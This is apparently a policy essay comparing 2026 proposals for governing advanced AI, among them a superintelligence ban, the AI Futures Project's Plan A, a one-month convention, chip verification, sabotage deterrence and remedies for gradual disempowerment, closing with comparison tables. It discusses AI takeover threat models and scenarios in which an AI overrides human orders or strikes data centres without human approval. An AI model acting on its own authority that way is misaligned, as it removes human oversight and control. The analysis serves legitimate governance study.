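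In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Its supporters included staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it had little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

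The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has these traits by the sponsors' own account. The definition would indeed be hard to apply. A system that can prove theorems no mathematician could prove exceeds human ability in one field, and the law would have to specify in how many fields a system may do so before it is banned. Aguirre's numerical limits are easier to apply, but they measure danger only indirectly.

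### Slowing down together

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a "Plan A" in which the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Both governments begin by declaring where their AI chips are and pausing all new training. After long negotiations, training resumes in data centres that each side can inspect. Companies still compete for customers, but they publish their research methods and stay below a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI roughly as able as the best human experts, and use it to work on alignment for as long as necessary. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that there would be no global regulator, and that each government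 would regulate its own companies while the others checked.

The group considered a complete halt, which it calls Plan S, but expects it would collapse. Treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades, and the last expired in 2026. If an agreement on AI had a 5 per cent chance of failing each year, it would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 21 per cent chance of lasting thirty. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, the group accepts that Plan S would be better if the agreement were stable and if more capable AI did little to help safety research.

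Change would still feel fast under Plan A. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs. Everyone else lives on a "citizen's dividend", so they depend on the state in the way that worries Duvenaud. Plan A therefore protects much better against an AI takeover or a monopoly on AI than against gradual disempowerment.

The plan also ends with a partial handover. Around 2040, once researchers are very sure that AI is aligned, governments give it the final say over nuclear weapons and similar powers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains that presidents would still make ordinary policy, but an AI could refuse to launch missiles for someone attempting a coup. People who want to keep the power to reverse every decision would have to stop following the plan before the handover.

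The group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did, there would still be about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. He compares this to "playing Russian roulette with everyone" but considers every alternative worse.

### What if the agreement collapsed?

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson identifies Plan A's most serious weakness. The plan holds back software progress but lets countries keep adding computing power, which researchers can use to make AI safer. If the agreement failed, someone could use the added computing power for an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes such an explosion about five times as fast. The table applies this estimate to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

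| When the agreement fails | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | The same | The same | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times as much | 25 times as fast | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times as much | 625 times as fast | 14 hours |

Someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain without Plan A has little to lose from this. It matters much more to someone who expects a shortage of computing power to prevent an explosion, because Plan A would remove that shortage.

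The plan is meant to make cheating pointless by placing each country's new data centres where the other could destroy them. The United States would build in Mongolia and China in Canada. If either country broke the agreement, the other would destroy the cheater's computers. Davidson doubts that the other country would go through with this. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but here it would deter the country enforcing the agreement, since China could not destroy American data centres without losing its own. Both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would be most of the economy.

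Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a plan meant to keep people in control would then leave one of the most important decisions in history to AI.

Davidson leans towards freezing the supply of chips instead and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, whereas destroying data centres already built would be very hard. But hidden projects can steal software more easily than hardware, and small models with reasoning that people can't read may be harder to align than large ones with readable reasoning. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer, and he still sympathises with Plan A overall.

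### A month to negotiate

The philosopher William MacAskill asks for much less time in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, a January 2026 note for Forethought. The United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for one month once an intelligence explosion was close. A panel of experts, guided by technical tests and economic data, would decide when that was. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates to a convention, which would draft treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and how to protect democracy once machines could do the work of soldiers and police.

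The plan covers more kinds of lost control than most, but only because it leaves the convention to find the remedies. A month is very short for that, so delegates would need to arrive with drafts. MacAskill expects that a set date would encourage people to write these drafts, and that AI could help with the negotiations. If the month wasn't long enough, the convention could extend it.

A reader of the note pointed out that the panel might declare an explosion that never came, or that governments might neglect slower dangers while waiting for one. The treaties might also fail to bind the country that won. MacAskill suggests that the delegates could agree to develop AI through an international project after the pause, so that the other countries would have more than a promise to rely on.

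### Could anyone check?

An agreement between rivals works only if they can catch each other cheating. Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can judge what a program might do. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they are the size of small cities and use as much electricity as whole power stations produce. Sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, would help inspectors find chips held elsewhere. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten.

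Chips could also help enforce the rules. An inspector can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres. Aguirre describes chips that connect only to approved neighbours, which would limit the size of any cluster, and chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their licence. Other chips could produce cryptographic proof of how much computation a training run had used.

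The equipment for inspecting data centres would take a year or two to develop. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the first devices would cost less than $10 billion in total, and that verification would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. For a $20 billion data centre, that is $20 million to $200 million, which is cheap compared with the advantage each side fears losing.

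The missing 1.5 per cent of chips is a bigger problem. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, but this estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they improved by a factor of 2.5 each year, as in Aguirre's example, then after about four and a half years the hidden chips could do as much as all the world's chips could at the start. The agreement would therefore have to restrict better algorithms or keep them from the secret project, and the second would be difficult under Plan A's policy of publishing research.

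Somebody also has to interpret what the inspectors find. Unexplained activity in a data centre might be an accounting error or the start of a secret training run, and a president whose career depended on the agreement would have a strong reason to prefer the innocent explanation. Chip inspections can help prevent a race or a takeover, but they would not detect gradual disempowerment, because they can't show whether ministers still understand the advice they get from AI.

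### Threatening whoever rushes ahead

Deterrence needs no treaty, because each country would enforce it for itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in 2025 that rivals would sabotage any country's bid for AI dominance. They might begin with cyberattacks that spoiled a training run, and bomb a data centre only if those failed. Countries could also sabotage a rival's reckless project, since a system that escaped from one country would endanger the others.

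Deterrence would let countries keep building and selling ordinary AI at nearly full speed, so it appeals to people who think a ban or a long delay would sacrifice too much. But countries would have to recognise a bid for dominance in time. Suppose 20 of 1,000 large training runs are such bids, and that spies detect 90 per cent of them but mistake 5 per cent of the ordinary runs for bids. They would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so nearly three-quarters of the alarms would be wrong. Waiting for better evidence would reduce the false alarms but give a real bid more time to succeed.

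A country might answer a mistaken attack with one of its own. The war games that Katzke and Futerman cite and Root's model of sabotage both make this a serious worry. Governments could reduce the danger by agreeing beforehand on what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities. But even if the threat of attack keeps one country from dominating the rest, it doesn't prevent them all from gradually handing decisions to AI.

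### Spreading power

Drago and Laine's answer to the intelligence curse has three parts, which they call averting, diffusing and democratising. Averting means making catastrophes less likely without putting AI under central control, for example by improving defences against engineered diseases and cyberattacks. If society could survive the misuse of AI, governments would have less reason to restrict the technology to a few trusted companies. Diffusing means giving ordinary people access to AI, preferably in forms that make workers more useful instead of replacing them. Democratising means making institutions answer to citizens while citizens still have bargaining power.

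No single authority could enforce this programme, because it depends on developers, investors and voters. It would slow AI development relatively little. Its weakest point is that some companies would have to give up profitable automation. If replacing workers is cheaper than assisting them, a company that assists its workers will lose business to competitors that replace theirs.

Diffusion can also make people less safe. Aguirre notes that users can usually remove a model's safeguards once its weights are public. He also doubts that open models would do much to spread power, since Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite open alternatives. He would prefer AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first, and public funds that own shares in AI companies and pay dividends to citizens. Plan A would have companies publish their methods but not the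 weights of their best models. This would spread knowledge more safely than releasing the weights, but people would still depend on companies for access to those models.

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy for gradual disempowerment: measuring people's influence, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and researching how to align whole societies. The country with the automated food supply could use all of them. It could test every year whether officials could still overrule the system. It could require human approval before anyone emptied the grain reserve, and tax the system's profits to pay for human planners. Farmers and shoppers could have AI delegates to argue for their interests when ministers set the system's goals. Researchers would study how food companies, voters and ministers influenced one another, because fixing the problem in one group can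 shift it to another.

These remedies address the gradual loss of control that most other plans neglect. Governments could adopt many of them now, without a treaty. But some permanently slow a country's decisions, so the plan is weakest under intense competition.

### The politics of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called for AI companies around the world to improve their models more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up", in an essay quoted in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). He wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough, and he also asked for independent auditors and international cooperation. A few days earlier the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges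 AI slowdown*.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, agreed with Amodei. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Their agreement weakens the claim that nobody leading a race will ever ask to slow it down. But a company can endorse a slower pace without adopting one, and each still had a reason to wait for the others.

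President Trump refused to help, calling fears for humanity's survival a "hoax" and arguing that restricting American companies would only benefit Chinese ones, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry dismissed such fears in the same week. This was a poor start for Plan A, which needs both governments. However, the *Qiushi* essay two months later suggested that official opinion in China was less settled than the ministry's reply implied.

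Alexandr Wang, who with Hendrycks and Schmidt had proposed mutual sabotage, was by now Meta's chief AI officer. On 22 November, after an Anthropic mathematician released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, Wang warned on X that "superintelligence is arriving". *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes his view that models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research. Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control if AI improved itself without constraints. He criticised colleagues who thought superintelligence was inevitable and only its safety was in question, and wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

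In *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, Kanchwala (2026) reports that Wang wanted the industry to build AI that gives people more power instead of replacing their agency. His warning alarmed people on both sides of American politics. Jon Favreau, a former speechwriter for President Obama, and the conservative broadcaster Megyn Kelly both demanded a stronger response. Wang replied that the future he had warned of was not inevitable. As evidence of restraint, he pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and that Mark Zuckerberg wanted most computing power to serve customers instead of improving AI.

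A government could turn Zuckerberg's preference into a rule. Kokotajlo's group suggests requiring companies to use, for example, 80 per cent of their computing power for customers and only 20 per cent for research. A company that now uses half its chips for research would have to cut its research computing by 60 per cent. But its research computing would return to the old level once it owned two and a half times as many chips. Meta alone expects to spend at least $135 billion this year, mostly on AI infrastructure. The rule would therefore work only alongside a limit on total computing power.

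### Which plans let a country keep its lead?

Some preparation is compatible with racing. In September the research organisation RAND proposed a "Freedom of Action" strategy to secure both American advantage and humanity's "survival with agency". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, lists its main parts, including safety research, technology for verifying possible agreements, better-prepared security agencies and emergency plans. These would cost money but slow development very little. They also postpone the hardest decision, because a government might at some point have to choose between its advantage and human control.

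MacAskill's pause is compatible with any lead of well over a month. Deterrence lets a country stay ahead but not use its lead to dominate others, so it conflicts with Aschenbrenner's idea of winning. Plan A gives up most of the American lead. Davidson says American computing power would fall from ten times China's to less than twice China's by 2040, and that China would also see American algorithms. He worries that if the agreement failed, China could win and put the world under one dictator. He still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would raise the risk of a global dictatorship.

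Kokotajlo now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that China's progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow China too. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese developers extract capabilities from American models, which gives his argument some support. But Chinese developers could keep copying existing American models during a slowdown, so the gap would still shrink. A short American slowdown might give up little of the American lead, but a long one would probably need China to join.

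| Plan | Who enforces it | Loss of control it addresses | Main cost | Weakest point | Can the leader keep its lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Limits on computing power** | Governments, through courts and chip suppliers | AI takeover and AI-enabled coups | AGI's benefits arrive later | Better algorithms need less computing power | In AI tools, but not in AGI |
| **Ban on superintelligence** | Governments, ideally under a treaty | AI takeover | The benefits of superintelligence | Hard to define, with little political support | Not in superintelligence |
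| **Plan A** | The United States and China, inspecting each other | AI takeover and monopolies on AI | About ten years' delay | A much faster explosion if the agreement fails | Mostly not |
| **One-month convention** | The United States and others that pause | Whatever its treaties cover | One month, or longer if extended | The winner may ignore the treaties | Yes, if it is well over a month |
| **Threat of sabotage** | Each country for itself | One country's bid for dominance, or a reckless project | Risk of war | False alarms and escalation | Yes, but not to dominate others |
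| **Averting, diffusing and democratising** | Developers, investors and voters | A few people or companies taking power | Some profitable automation | Replacing workers may be cheaper than assisting them | Partly, since open technology also helps rivals |
| **Remedies for gradual disempowerment** | Governments, preferably together | Slow loss of influence to AI | Slower decisions, permanently | Competition from countries that don't adopt them | Only if oversight costs little speed |
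| **Freedom of Action** | The American government | Several kinds, by preparing for them | Public money | Leaves open when to give up speed | Yes |
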